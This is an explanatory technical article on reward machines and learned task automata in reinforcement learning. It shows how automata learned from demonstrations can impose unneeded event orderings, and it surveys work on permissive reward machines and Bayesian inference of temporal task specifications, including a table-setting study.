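# Learned task automata that refuse reward to valid orderings of events

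## Task automata and the orders they accept

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions in an environment and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. For tasks with several stages, the reward can come from a task automaton, a small state machine that reads the events of an episode in order and determines whether the agent has completed the task. Engineers write some task automata by hand. Algorithms learn others from a few successful examples, and these learned automata are prone to requiring an order of events that the examples only happened to share. If the agent collects wood before iron in every example, the automaton may require that order, and an agent that collects iron first then gets no reward, even though the person who set the task would have accepted either order.

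### Events, traces and memory

A task automaton reads high-level events instead of the raw environment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a labelling function to map each step the agent takes to the set of events that are true at that step. For example, "wood collected" is an event, but a move from one empty cell to the next produces none. The sequence of events from one episode is a trace, and a trace of someone carrying out the task successfully is a demonstration. A full trace has an entry for every step, most of them empty, and two events can share a step, but it does no harm to drop the empty entries and treat events as occurring one at a time.

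In a Minecraft-like grid world, an agent makes a bridge by collecting wood and iron in either order and then using the factory. Earlier researchers had written this task and nine others as "sketches", lists of sub-goals in one fixed order, so the bridge sketch had to put either the wood or the iron first. When Toro Icarte and colleagues turned the ten tasks into automata, they removed the unnecessary ordering constraints, and six of the tasks turned out to allow more than one order. They could do this because they knew what the tasks were for, whereas a learning algorithm has only the traces to work from.

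A simpler task shows why the reward needs a memory. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Entering the office earns 1 if the agent has already been to the coffee machine and 0 otherwise, although its position on the grid is the same in both cases. The reward depends on history (it is non-Markovian), so a policy based only on position cannot determine whether the office is the right place to go. The same is true for an agent standing next to the factory. An automaton's current state supplies the missing information. The agent chooses its action using both its position and the automaton's state. Given both, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning work again. The automaton's memory is finite, so it can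 record "has wood" but cannot keep an unlimited count.

### Two automata for one task

A task automaton is usually a deterministic finite automaton. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) defines this by five parts: the states $Q$, of which there are finitely many; the alphabet $A$ (here, the events); the start state $q_0$; the accepting states $F$; and a transition function $\delta$, which gives the next state for each state and event. The automaton accepts a trace if reading it from $q_0$ ends in a state in $F$. Its language is the set of all traces it accepts.

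The correct machine for the bridge task, the either-order automaton, has five states. The table gives the next state for each event; the fifth state, "done", is the accepting state, and reaching it ends the episode.

| Current state | wood | iron | factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | wood only | iron only | stay |
| wood only | stay | both | stay |
| iron only | both | stay | stay |
| both | stay | stay | done |

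Drawn as a graph, the automaton is a diamond with a tail. Two paths leave the start, one through "wood only" and one through "iron only", and they meet again at "both". The ordering constraints form a partial order, in which wood and iron must both come before the factory but can come in either order. The underwater robot in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) has the same kind of freedom, since its mission is to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in any order.

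Deleting the "iron only" row and changing the one entry that led to it produces the wood-first automaton, in which collecting iron first makes no progress. The only remaining path is wood, then iron, then factory. This is a valid way to build a bridge, but the task does not require collecting wood before iron.

A reward machine is a task automaton that also gives reward on its transitions. The simplest version for the bridge gives 1 on the transition into "done" and 0 on all others. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) instead give −1 for every transition until the goal and 0 on reaching it, so a slower success gets a lower total reward. Parac and colleagues add a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure.

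### From demonstrations to automata

Some learners take their traces from the agent's own episodes, as in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues. Others, including Watanabe and colleagues' learner, start from demonstrations. A standard first step with demonstrations is to build a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a demonstration.

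With a single demonstration, "wood, iron, factory", the prefix tree is a chain of four states: the start, "wood", "wood, iron" and the complete trace, which is accepting. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) proves that the prefix tree of a finite set of traces accepts exactly that set, so this tree accepts only the demonstrated trace. It is already the strictest form of the wood-first automaton. The extra constraint comes from the data and requires no faulty inference, because a single trace always has its events in some order.

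Adding a second demonstration, "iron, wood, factory", gives the tree a second branch. Two traces share states only while their beginnings agree (*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016)), and these two differ from the first event, so they share only the start state. The tree now has seven states and accepts two traces. It no longer constrains the order of wood and iron, but only because someone demonstrated both orders, and N interchangeable events have N! orders to demonstrate. The tree also still rejects "wood, wood, iron, factory", in which the agent picks up a spare piece of wood.

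To accept traces beyond the demonstrations, the learner has to generalise. The standard method is state merging, which treats two states of the tree as one. The merged state keeps all the transitions into and out of both. If it then has two transitions for the same event, the algorithm also merges their targets to make the result deterministic, as *Human in the Loop* (2017) describes. Merging may add traces to the language but never removes any, because every path through the old automaton remains.

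If the learner merges the state after "wood, iron" with the state after "iron, wood" in the two-branch tree, the two final states merge too, because each merged state has a single outgoing transition, on factory. The seven-state tree becomes the five-state diamond, and the language does not change. If the learner instead merges the state after "wood" with the state after "iron", either material can lead into the new state and either can lead out of it. The automaton then also accepts "wood, wood, factory" and "iron, iron, factory", neither of which builds a bridge.

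Automata theory has an exact criterion for which of these merges are safe. As Fernando and colleagues state it, two beginnings can share a state if and only if no continuation completes one of them and not the other. The beginnings "wood, iron" and "iron, wood" can share a state because the same continuations finish the task after both. This is not true of "wood" and "iron", since "iron, factory" finishes the task after "wood" but leaves the agent with two loads of iron after "iron". A learner can't apply the criterion directly, because it depends on the intended language, which is what has to be learned. Only the continuations in the demonstrations are available, so practical algorithms use substitutes such as statistical tests of how alike two states look.

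With one demonstration the problem is worse. Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994), in *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, treat learning as a search through a lattice built from the positive examples, ranging from the unmerged automaton to the one with all states merged. The four-state chain has fifteen possible groupings of its states. To accept "iron, wood, factory", the automaton must allow iron at the start, which requires merging the start with the state after "wood". It must then allow wood after iron, which requires merging the third state with those two. Only two of the fifteen groupings do this, and both also accept "factory" on its own, without any materials. Starting from that one demonstration, merging therefore cannot remove the unneeded constraint without also removing the needed ones.

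Negative examples would at least limit how far a learned automaton can generalise. Dupont and colleagues define a border set, the most general automata that still exclude a given set of negative traces. Successful demonstrations provide no negative traces, so without another constraint, a specification that accepts every behaviour would fit the data. Watanabe and colleagues add a safety rule partly for this reason.

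### Rejecting too much and accepting too much

Let $L^*$ be the intended language and $\hat{L}$ the language of the learned automaton. The learned automaton is under-generalised if it rejects some trace that satisfies the task ($L^* \setminus \hat{L}$ is not empty), and over-generalised if it accepts some trace that does not ($\hat{L} \setminus L^*$ is not empty). Clun, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*, call these traces false negatives and false positives respectively, and measure them with recall (the share of intended traces that the learned automaton accepts) and precision (the share of accepted traces that are intended).

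On the bridge task one can count by hand. Among traces of at most three events, exactly two are correct. Writing W, I and F for the three events:

| Learned automaton | Accepts, up to three events | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of one demonstration | WIF | 1 | 1/2 |
| Same tree, start merged with the state after W | IF, WIF | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Same tree, first three states merged | F, WF, IF, WWF, WIF, IWF, IIF | 2/7 | 1 |
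| Tree of two demonstrations | WIF, IWF | 1 | 1 |
| Same tree, states after W and after I merged | WIF, IWF, WWF, IIF | 1/2 | 1 |

In the second row, a single merge has produced an automaton that makes both kinds of error. It gives reward for a bridge built without wood, and it still rejects sequences in which iron comes before wood. An automaton can therefore accept some invalid sequences while rejecting some valid ones.

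The scores in the fourth row are perfect partly because the traces are short. Clun and colleagues warn that measured accuracy can change with trace length. When four events are allowed, there are ten more correct traces, such as ones with an extra load of wood or a premature visit to the factory. The tree of two demonstrations accepts none of them, so its recall falls from 1 to 1/6.

### When an event arrives out of order

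A prefix tree has no transition for an event that no demonstration had at that point. To use the tree as a reward machine, the designer has to define the missing transitions, commonly in one of two ways.

One option is for the automaton to stay in its current state when an event continues no known plan, as in the machines that Varricchione and colleagues build. Suppose an agent with a wood-first automaton of this type collects iron first. The automaton's state doesn't change. It advances when the agent collects wood, but not when the agent then takes both materials to the factory, because only collecting iron can advance it from that state. The agent has to collect iron a second time and then return to the factory.

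An agent that collects iron before wood must collect iron again to satisfy a wood-first automaton. This is only an inconvenience if iron is plentiful, but if the event can happen only once, the agent can no longer complete the task. In the delivery world of *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), an agent collects a box by entering its cell, which clears the cell, so later visits don't trigger the event. If iron worked the same way, an agent that reached it too early could never satisfy the automaton. The episode would run to its time limit without reward, and nothing would indicate when the task had become impossible.

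The other way is to treat the unexpected event as a failure and send the automaton to a rejecting state. Some tasks call for this. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a world of moving coloured balls that has both kinds of task. In "red then green", touching other colours is harmless, while in the strict version touching any colour but the next one fails the task. In the bridge task, the strict reading ends the episode immediately if the agent picks up iron first. The agent at least gets a clear signal, but it learns from that signal to avoid the iron.

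Of the twelve correct traces with at most four events, the strict wood-first automaton accepts one, and the forgiving version, which ignores out-of-order events, accepts seven. Only one of those seven begins with iron, "iron, wood, iron, factory", and it requires collecting iron twice. Where iron can be collected only once, both versions reject every trace in which iron precedes wood.

Tabular Q-learning with a reward machine converges to a policy that is optimal for that machine, given enough visits to every state and action. Varricchione and colleagues point out that this policy may not be optimal for the task, because the machine may require event a before event b in situations where doing b first would be quicker. They argue that the policy is guaranteed to be optimal for the task only if the machine encodes every way of achieving it. An unneeded ordering constraint in the automaton is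 therefore a mistake in the objective rather than a failure of learning, and more training only makes the agent better at pursuing that objective.

In an example corridor, the agent starts at cell 0, with iron at cell 2, wood at cell 5 and the factory at cell 7, and it collects whatever it walks over. Under the either-order automaton, the best policy walks straight ahead and finishes the bridge in 7 steps. Under the forgiving wood-first automaton, with iron that replenishes itself, the best policy walks to the wood, turns back for iron and then heads for the factory, which takes 13 steps. A training curve of that automaton's own reward would still show convergence, because the policy is optimal for that automaton. If the iron can be collected only once, no policy earns any reward under the forgiving automaton. Under the strict automaton, every route to the wood fails when the agent reaches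 the iron at cell 2. If the iron and wood swap places, all the automata reward the same 7-step walk, so an engineer who tested only in that corridor would have no reason to suspect the wood-first constraint.

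## Craft World: rewarding one plan or every plan

The wood-first constraint in that corridor came from deleting a row of a table. When an algorithm learns its constraints from examples, it is hard to separate how often it infers a constraint that the task doesn't have from how much the agent loses by obeying one. Reward machines made from plans let a researcher measure the loss alone. A planning program works from a written description of the world rather than inferring constraints from examples, and the researcher can give the agent one solution or all of them and compare the results.

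Varricchione and colleagues ran this comparison in Craft World, the Minecraft-like grid that the bridge task comes from. They were extending work from Toronto by Illanes, Yan and colleagues, who turned plans into reward machines in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and found that agents did better when the plan left the order of some actions open.

### Plans and their linearisations

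A planning domain describes the world with facts that are true or false, such as "has wood", and with planning actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. "Get wood" has no preconditions and makes "has wood" true. "Use factory" requires wood and iron, uses up both and produces a bridge. A planning action can stand for many moves on the grid. "Get wood", for example, covers the whole walk to a cell with wood in it.

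Varricchione and colleagues' domain adds a rope bridge as an alternative to the iron bridge. The agent makes it by taking wood and grass to a toolshed. A sequential plan lists the actions in one fixed order, for example "get wood, get iron, use factory". A partial-order plan is a collection of actions with a partial order over them, and the agent can do any action once it has done every action ordered before it. A linearisation is a sequential plan that contains all of these actions in an order that respects the partial order. The partial-order plan for the iron bridge has the same constraints as the either-order automaton, so it has two linearisations. The rope bridge plan also has two, so the bridge task has two partial-order plans and four sequential plans.

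Another plan, for mining a gem, is less regular. The agent gets wood, makes a stick at a workbench, combines the stick with iron at the toolshed to make an axe, and mines the gem with it. Four of the five actions must happen in a fixed order, but the agent can get the iron at any point before it visits the toolshed. It can do this before getting the wood, between the wood and the workbench, or after the workbench, so the plan has three linearisations.

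The planner that produces these plans works backwards from the goal and adds ordering constraints only where they are needed. Two actions can supply the goal, a bridge, so the search branches. On the factory branch, "use factory" still lacks wood and iron, so the planner adds "get wood" and "get iron" and places each before "use factory". For each, it records a causal link, which lists the fact the action supplies and the later action that requires it. It then looks for threats, which are actions that would destroy that fact between the two linked actions, such as another step that uses up the wood, and moves them before or after the link. Getting iron neither supplies anything that "get wood" requires nor destroys the wood, so the planner leaves the two unordered. After finding one plan, it backtracks and tries the other suppliers and orderings until it has found every plan.

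Trapasso and Jonsson (2025), in *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, build reward machines for teams of agents from plans of this kind and note that the procedure guarantees that any total ordering consistent with the plan's constraints solves the task. A learner with only traces has no list of preconditions and effects, so if wood comes before iron in all its traces, the learner can't check whether the iron depends on the wood.

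### From plans to machines

Illanes and colleagues turn a sequential plan into a chain of states that works like the forgiving wood-first automaton. For a partial-order plan, they use one state for each subset of the plan's actions that the agent might have completed. The plan for the iron bridge has three actions, so there are eight subsets. The agent can reach only five of them, because the factory does nothing until it has both materials, and those five are the states of the either-order automaton.

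Varricchione and colleagues' maximally permissive reward machine covers all the partial-order plans at once. Its states are histories, each one a sequence of the sets of facts that have been true so far. To build it, they take every linearisation of every partial-order plan, follow it from the starting facts, and keep each unfinished beginning as a state. When an event occurs in state $u$, the machine computes the new set of facts

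$$S = (\text{last}(u) \setminus P^-) \cup P^+,$$

where $\text{last}(u)$ is the latest set of facts in the history, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the facts that the event made true and false. If $S$ satisfies the goal, the machine moves to its final state. If adding $S$ to the history gives the beginning of some linearisation, it moves to that longer history. Otherwise it stays where it is. With this machine's reward of −1 per step until the goal, and no discounting, an agent that finishes in $n$ steps gets a total of $-(n-1)$.

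For the bridge task, this gives nine states: the start, three histories with one material, four with two materials, and the final state. "Wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood" are separate states, even though the only step left after either is a visit to the factory. Merging histories that end in the same facts would reduce the nine states to seven without changing which traces earn the final reward. For the task of getting either gold or the gem, it would reduce twenty states to eleven.

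### Why more plans cannot lower the best reward

Varricchione and colleagues prove a ranking of the three kinds of machine. Let $\rho^*_{\text{all}}$, $\rho^*_{\text{partial}}$ and $\rho^*_{\text{seq}}$ be the best policies for a machine made from all partial-order plans, from one partial-order plan and from one sequential plan, and let $v_\rho(s)$ be the expected reward from state $s$ under policy $\rho$. For every state $s$ of the environment,

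$$v_{\rho^*_{\text{all}}}(s) \ge v_{\rho^*_{\text{partial}}}(s) \ge v_{\rho^*_{\text{seq}}}(s).$$

The proof starts with an agent that has the best policy for "wood, iron, factory". Its walk completes the partial-order plan in the same number of steps, since that sequence is one of the plan's linearisations. An agent with the partial-order machine can take that walk or any quicker one that collects the iron first, so its best reward can't be lower. By the same reasoning, the best reward with the full set of partial-order plans can't be lower than with just one.

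In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) had already proved a similar ranking for agents that choose among ready-made skills such as "go to the office". Each restriction reduces the set of policies open to the agent, which can remove the best policy but can't add a better one.

The proof of the second inequality works only if the sequential plan is a linearisation of the partial-order plan it is compared with. Otherwise, the sequential plan can do better even though it allows only one order of actions. For example, if a gem lies close to the agent and the nearest iron bridge would take a long detour, a strict sequential plan for the gem will beat a partial-order plan for gold by way of an iron bridge.

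A separate theorem shows that the permissive machine is optimal for the real task, meaning that its best policy uses as few low-level actions as possible, when the planning domain is adequate for the goal. A domain is adequate if its facts can express the goal and a fastest policy passes through all the events of some plan, in an order that the plan allows. The machine then rewards that fastest policy, so the agent can learn it. But the machine rewards only the ways of doing the task that the domain can describe. If the domain leaves out grass, for example, every plan uses an iron bridge, and the condition fails wherever a rope bridge would be quicker.

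### Three tasks, ten maps each

Varricchione and colleagues tested the ranking on three tasks. In the bridge task, the agent builds either kind of bridge. In the gold task, it builds a bridge and then uses it to reach gold. In the gold-or-gem task, it can either get the gold this way or make an axe and mine the gem. They generated ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each task and trained one agent per machine on each map. There was one machine for every sequential plan, one for every partial-order plan and one for the full set. This required seven agents per map for the bridge and gold tasks and eleven for gold-or-gem, or 250 in all.

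Each agent trained for 10 million steps of Q-learning, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps that started from random cells. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers tested it from five fixed starting cells on its own map. In all three tasks, the agents with the permissive machine finished with the highest median reward, followed by those with a single partial-order plan and then those with a sequential plan.

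The experiment is stronger evidence for the ranking than for the size of the loss. The researchers chose maps and starting cells so that the quickest plan would depend on the starting place. On the first bridge map, for instance, an iron bridge is more convenient from the upper half and a rope bridge from the lower half. On maps where one plan is best from everywhere, a machine with only that plan would lose nothing. The curves for single plans also pool good and bad plans for each map, so they show how a typical plan performs, not the best one.

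### Separating order from choice of plan

A machine made from one partial-order plan fixes what the agent makes but leaves the order open where the plan allows. A machine made from a sequential plan fixes the order too. The gap between the permissive agents and the partial-order agents therefore measures how much worse agents do when the choice of plan is fixed. The gap between the partial-order agents and the sequential agents measures how much worse they do when the order is also fixed, and only this gap bears directly on unneeded ordering constraints.

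In the bridge and gold tasks, the pooled results allow a fair comparison of sequential and partial-order agents. Each partial-order plan has two linearisations, so both groups are split evenly between agents that aim for an iron bridge and agents that aim for a rope bridge. The remaining difference is that the sequential agents follow a fixed order. In gold-or-gem, three of the seven sequential plans lead to the gem, compared with one of the three partial-order plans, so part of the gap between the groups in that task could come from the mix of plans.

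The paper's most striking example concerns the choice of plan. On one gold-or-gem map, Varricchione and colleagues traced the routes of the permissive agent and the three partial-order agents from the same starting cell. The permissive agent went for the gem and took 60 steps, as did the agent with only the gem plan. The agent that had to use a rope bridge reached the gold in 63 steps, and the agent that had to use an iron bridge had not learned to complete the task after all 10 million training steps. Each agent could reorder its actions as far as its plan allowed, so neither the three extra steps nor the failure is evidence that a fixed order hurts performance. The iron-bridge plan may still have been possible on that map, since an agent can also fail because it never explored the right route.

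An earlier experiment better isolates the effect of order. In *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) took sequential plans from a standard planner and relaxed their order to get partial-order plans. One agent strictly followed the sequential plan. Another learned to choose, at each point, among the actions that would advance the partial-order plan. Both had the same skills for carrying out individual actions.

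In OfficeWorld, a small grid where a robot fetches coffee and mail, the flexible agent's routes after 10,000 training episodes were about 3 steps longer than the best that any method found, and the strict agent's were about 6 steps longer. In the Minecraft-like world, after 100,000 episodes, the flexible agent's routes were about 3 steps longer than the best and the strict agent's about 12. The fixed order therefore added about 3 steps in OfficeWorld and 9 in the Minecraft-like world. The strict agent's performance also levelled off early, as one would expect if it was limited by its plan rather than by a lack of practice.

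### The price of permissiveness

The permissive agents in Craft World learned more slowly than the others in all three tasks, most noticeably in gold-or-gem. In a two-page summary of the work, Varricchione and colleagues suggest that an agent with more ways to succeed has to explore more before it finds a good one. They recommend the permissive machine mainly when the quality of the final policy matters most.

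Some of the delay may come from using histories as states. Tabular Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each combination of grid cell and machine state. An agent that has learned the way to the factory after collecting wood and then iron has to learn it again after collecting iron and then wood, although the best route from any cell is the same. Merging those histories would remove the repetition and still let the agent collect the materials in either order.

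The ranking theorem compares the best policies that the machines allow, so it doesn't settle which agent will be ahead at a given point in training. In the last of the four OfficeWorld tasks in the 2020 experiments by Illanes and colleagues, less restricted agents ended up with better routes but took longer to find them. An agent with a partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to settle on routes about 10 steps longer than optimal. An agent that could choose any skill at any time needed at least 1.8 million training steps to do as well, though it eventually got to within 5 steps of optimal. Plain Q-learning, with no plan, reached the optimum after 3.85 million training steps.

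In their Minecraft-like world, the ranking reversed. The agent that followed a strict sequence got reasonable results after very little training, while the agent with a partial-order plan did no better than one with no plan. Illanes and colleagues point to a mismatch between the planning domain and the grid. An agent that carries wood across a tool bench automatically turns the wood into a plank, even if it needs the wood for something else, and the plan doesn't account for such accidents. Adding a monitor that checks which parts of the plan still apply improved performance a good deal, but the agent still didn't find high-quality routes. Their ranking theorem assumes that the domain describes the effects of each skill correctly, so this result doesn't contradict it. In practice, though, removing an unneeded constraint can make an agent worse off if the strict order was also preventing such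 accidents.

The learning algorithm also affects how much is lost by rewarding only one plan. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) used a model checker, a program that tests whether a strategy for a task exists and returns one if it does. For the task of bringing coffee and mail to the office, it returned a strategy that fetches the mail first, so the resulting machine required mail before coffee, even though the task allowed either order. The machine had this extra constraint because the researchers had asked for a single strategy, which, like a single demonstration, puts the events in some order.

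They compared this machine with a hand-written one that accepts either order. With plain Q-learning, the agent with the mail-first machine reached the optimal reward per step sooner, so on that map the unneeded constraint saved training time, and the curves showed no drawback. The result reversed with an algorithm that also learns from counterfactual experiences. After each real step, this algorithm computes what the machine would have done from each of its other states and learns from those cases too. The either-order machine has one more state, which gives its agent four experiences per step instead of three, and this agent converged first. Leaving the order open therefore does not have to slow training.

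The number of plans is a harder problem, because in the worst case the set of partial-order plans grows exponentially with the number of actions in the domain. If a goal needs $k$ independent parts and the agent can make each part in two ways, there are $2^k$ combinations. Even a single partial-order plan can allow many histories. With five materials that can be collected in any order, an agent can have collected 32 different subsets in 326 different sequences. With ten materials there are 1,024 subsets and 9,864,101 sequences. Varricchione and colleagues consider the number of plans manageable because planning domains usually have few actions, and they suggest sampling a varied selection where there are too many. Sampling would bring back some risk of the original error, since a selection could include one order and miss another that is better on some map. Trapasso and Jonsson use a single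 partial-order plan, which they don't require to be the best one, because planning for several agents at once already takes a lot of computation.

### When the layout changes

In a small corridor, the order in which the agent collects two materials changes how many steps it takes. The agent starts at cell 0, with iron at cell −1, wood at cell 3 and the factory at cell 5. Collecting the iron first takes 1 step to the iron, 4 to the wood and 2 to the factory, for a total of 7. Collecting the wood first takes 3 steps to the wood, 4 back to the iron and 6 to the factory, for a total of 13. The materials lie on opposite sides of the start, so the agent can reach either one without touching the other. Both orders therefore stay possible even if each material can be collected only once, and a constraint that requires the wood first adds 6 steps without making the task impossible.

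If the wood and iron swap places, the costs swap too:

| Layout | Iron-first machine | Wood-first machine | Either-order machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| iron at −1, wood at 3 | 7 steps | 13 steps | 7 steps |
| wood at −1, iron at 3 | 13 steps | 7 steps | 7 steps |

The size of the loss depends on the layout. Suppose one material is $a$ cells to the left of the start, the other is $b$ cells to the right, and the factory is further right, $f$ cells from the start. Going left first takes $a + (a+b) + (f-b) = 2a + f$ steps. Going right first takes $b + (a+b) + (a+f) = 2a + 2b + f$ steps. The difference is $2b$ because the agent walks between the start and the right-hand material two extra times. With $b = 3$, this gives the six-step difference in the table. Under Varricchione and colleagues' reward scheme, the total reward falls from −6 to −12.

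Now suppose the machine comes from demonstrations in the first layout. A person who takes the shortest route collects the iron first, so a prefix tree built from those demonstrations requires iron first. More demonstrations in the same layout would give the same tree. The constraint does no harm while the layout stays the same, and it may speed up training, as the mail-first constraint did in OfficeWorld. After the swap, the same machine requires the 13-step route and gives no reward for the 7-step one. Any method that infers ordering constraints from what people do has this problem, because people choose their order partly to suit the layout.

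Changing only the agent's starting point can also make the learned order the slower one. Suppose the factory in the first layout is moved to cell 1, halfway between the iron and the wood. From cell 0, collecting the iron first takes 7 steps and collecting the wood first takes 9. From cell 2, these numbers are reversed. If every demonstration began at cell 0, the demonstrations would favour iron first, and the resulting machine would make the agent take two extra steps whenever it started at cell 2, even with every object where it had been in the demonstrations.

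## Table setting: an unneeded order inferred from 71 demonstrations

Layout and habit can both lead people to repeat an order that the task doesn't require. In an experiment at MIT, six people set a dinner table 71 times in total, and a learning algorithm inferred from their demonstrations that the fork must go down before the spoon. The task had no such rule, and four of the demonstrations did not follow that order.

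Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced the algorithm, Bayesian specification inference, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). An extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), can also learn from failed attempts. The algorithm gives a probability to each of a large set of candidate specifications, then raises or lowers each probability according to how well the candidate fits the demonstrations. The resulting list of candidates and their updated probabilities is the posterior. The algorithm doesn't build a prefix tree or merge states.

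### Always, eventually, before

Each candidate is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Shah and colleagues allow three kinds of clause, and a trace has to satisfy all the clauses in a formula:

$$\varphi = \varphi_{\text{global}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{eventual}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{order}}$$

| Part | Form of a clause | Example |
|---|---|---|
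| always | $\mathbf{G}\,\tau$ | the person's wrists stay clear of the centrepiece |
| eventually | $\pi_a \to \mathbf{F}\,\omega_a$ | if the meal calls for a fork, the fork ends up in its place |
| before | $\pi_a \to (\neg\omega_b\,\mathbf{U}\,\omega_a)$ | if the meal calls for a fork, the spoon isn't in place until the fork is |

Here $\omega_a$ is true when piece $a$ is in its correct position, and $\pi_a$ is true when the meal calls for that piece. The researchers define these facts in advance, so the algorithm only has to work out which clauses belong in the formula.

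A formula like this translates directly into a task automaton. In Shah, Li and Shah's *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019), each state of the automaton records what the rest of the episode must still satisfy. Once the fork is in place, the clause "fork before spoon" is satisfied and drops out of the record. If the spoon goes down first, the clause is permanently false, and the agent can't fix this by placing the fork later. An unneeded ordering clause therefore works like the strict wood-first automaton.

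### Three priors over orders

The prior gives each formula a probability before the algorithm processes any demonstrations. Shah and colleagues compared three priors for the ordering clauses, each with a different method of generating random orders.

The single-chain prior puts the sub-tasks in a random order and requires exactly that order. It gives zero probability to any task that allows more than one order, so the algorithm could not infer such a task from any set of demonstrations.

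The chain-set prior shuffles the sub-tasks and then cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a 0.3 probability of a cut after each sub-task. Only sub-tasks in the same chain have to follow a fixed order. For example, the plates and the bowl could form one chain while each piece of cutlery is a chain of its own.

The forest prior adds sub-tasks one at a time. Each new one either starts a tree or goes somewhere below the root of an existing tree, and larger trees are more likely to receive it. A sub-task must come before everything below it in its tree, but sub-tasks on separate branches can come in any order. Unlike a set of chains, a forest can therefore require the plate before both the fork and the spoon while allowing those two in either order.

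None of these priors can express the either-order bridge task, because the factory would need two parents, wood and iron, and a sub-task in a chain or tree has only one. Whatever the demonstrations, the algorithm would have to either add an order between the wood and the iron or leave out one of the two constraints on the factory. The table task avoids this problem because its true order is a single chain of three pieces, with the other five free.

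### How a demonstration changes the odds

The likelihood is the probability of a demonstration if a given formula is the true one. Shah and colleagues can't calculate this exactly without a model of the person and the surroundings, so they substitute a rule that depends only on the number of clauses. Suppose a demonstration satisfies formula $\varphi_1$, which has $N_1$ clauses. Its likelihood under $\varphi_1$, compared with a formula $\varphi_2$ that has $N_2$ clauses, is

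$$\frac{P(\text{trace}\mid\varphi_1)}{P(\text{trace}\mid\varphi_2)} = \begin{cases} 2^{N_1}/2^{N_2} & \text{if the trace also satisfies } \varphi_2,\\ 2^{N_1}/\epsilon & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Each further clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the odds in favour of the longer formula, because if a coin toss decided whether each clause was true, only one outcome in $2^N$ would satisfy all $N$. The constant $\epsilon$ leaves a violated formula some probability, since people sometimes make mistakes.

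This rule follows the size principle, from the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts. If people choose at random among the traces a specification accepts, each trace has a probability of one in ten when the specification accepts ten traces and one in a thousand when it accepts a thousand. A trace that fits both specifications is therefore better evidence for the narrower one, and this advantage multiplies with each further demonstration that fits both.

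Doubling the likelihood is correct for a single pair of pieces, since requiring the fork before the spoon leaves exactly half of the table task's 6,720 valid orders. For long chains, the rule raises the likelihood too much because it treats the ordering clauses as independent, when many of them follow from the others. The formula has a clause for every pair in a chain, including pairs that aren't neighbours, so a chain of all eight pieces has 28 ordering clauses. These multiply the likelihood by $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, although eight pieces have only 40,320 possible orders.

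The alternative, complexity-independent likelihood is $1-\epsilon$ if the demonstration satisfies the formula and $\epsilon$ if it doesn't. Two formulas that fit every demonstration therefore have the same likelihood, and only the prior distinguishes them. For example, a formula that requires only a bowl on the table is as likely as the complete specification under this measure, because every correct demonstration satisfies both. This likelihood therefore tends to select uninformative formulas that accept too much, while the doubling likelihood can select formulas that are too restrictive.

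### Demonstrations from a program

Shah and colleagues first tested the algorithm on demonstrations from a simulated agent that visits points of interest on a flat map and avoids threats. They knew the true formula in each case, so they could count the correct and extra ordering constraints.

In the first scenario, the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order. With the single-chain prior, the doubling likelihood came closer to the true formula than the complexity-independent likelihood, which gave too much weight to simple formulas. From a few demonstrations, the algorithm found more of the true constraints with the forest prior than with the chain-set prior. It still hadn't recovered the whole formula after 30 demonstrations with the forest prior, but it eventually recovered the formula exactly with the chain-set prior.

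The second scenario had five points, three of them in a fixed order and two free. With ten or more demonstrations, both the chain-set and forest priors put the true formula among the five most probable. In the third scenario, all five points were free, and with ten or more demonstrations the true formula was the most probable under both priors. The forest prior still gave more weight to formulas with extra constraints.

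These results suggest that ten demonstrations are enough to remove most unneeded constraints. But they came from a program, and people are more repetitive.

### Fork before spoon

The table task used a large dinner plate, a smaller plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. The pieces varied by meal, but each piece always had the same position on the table. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The only true ordering constraints came from stacking, since the large plate had to go down before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. These constraints fix the order of three of the 28 pairs of pieces and leave the other 25 free.

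With the chain-set prior, the true formula was among the five most probable at every training set size. With the forest prior, the algorithm added constraints that the task didn't have. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula had one extra clause, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Only four of the demonstrations violated that clause.

The clause could survive four counterexamples because Shah and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that one violation would cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations. The four violations therefore cancel 16 of the 67 satisfying demonstrations, leaving 51 in favour of the clause.

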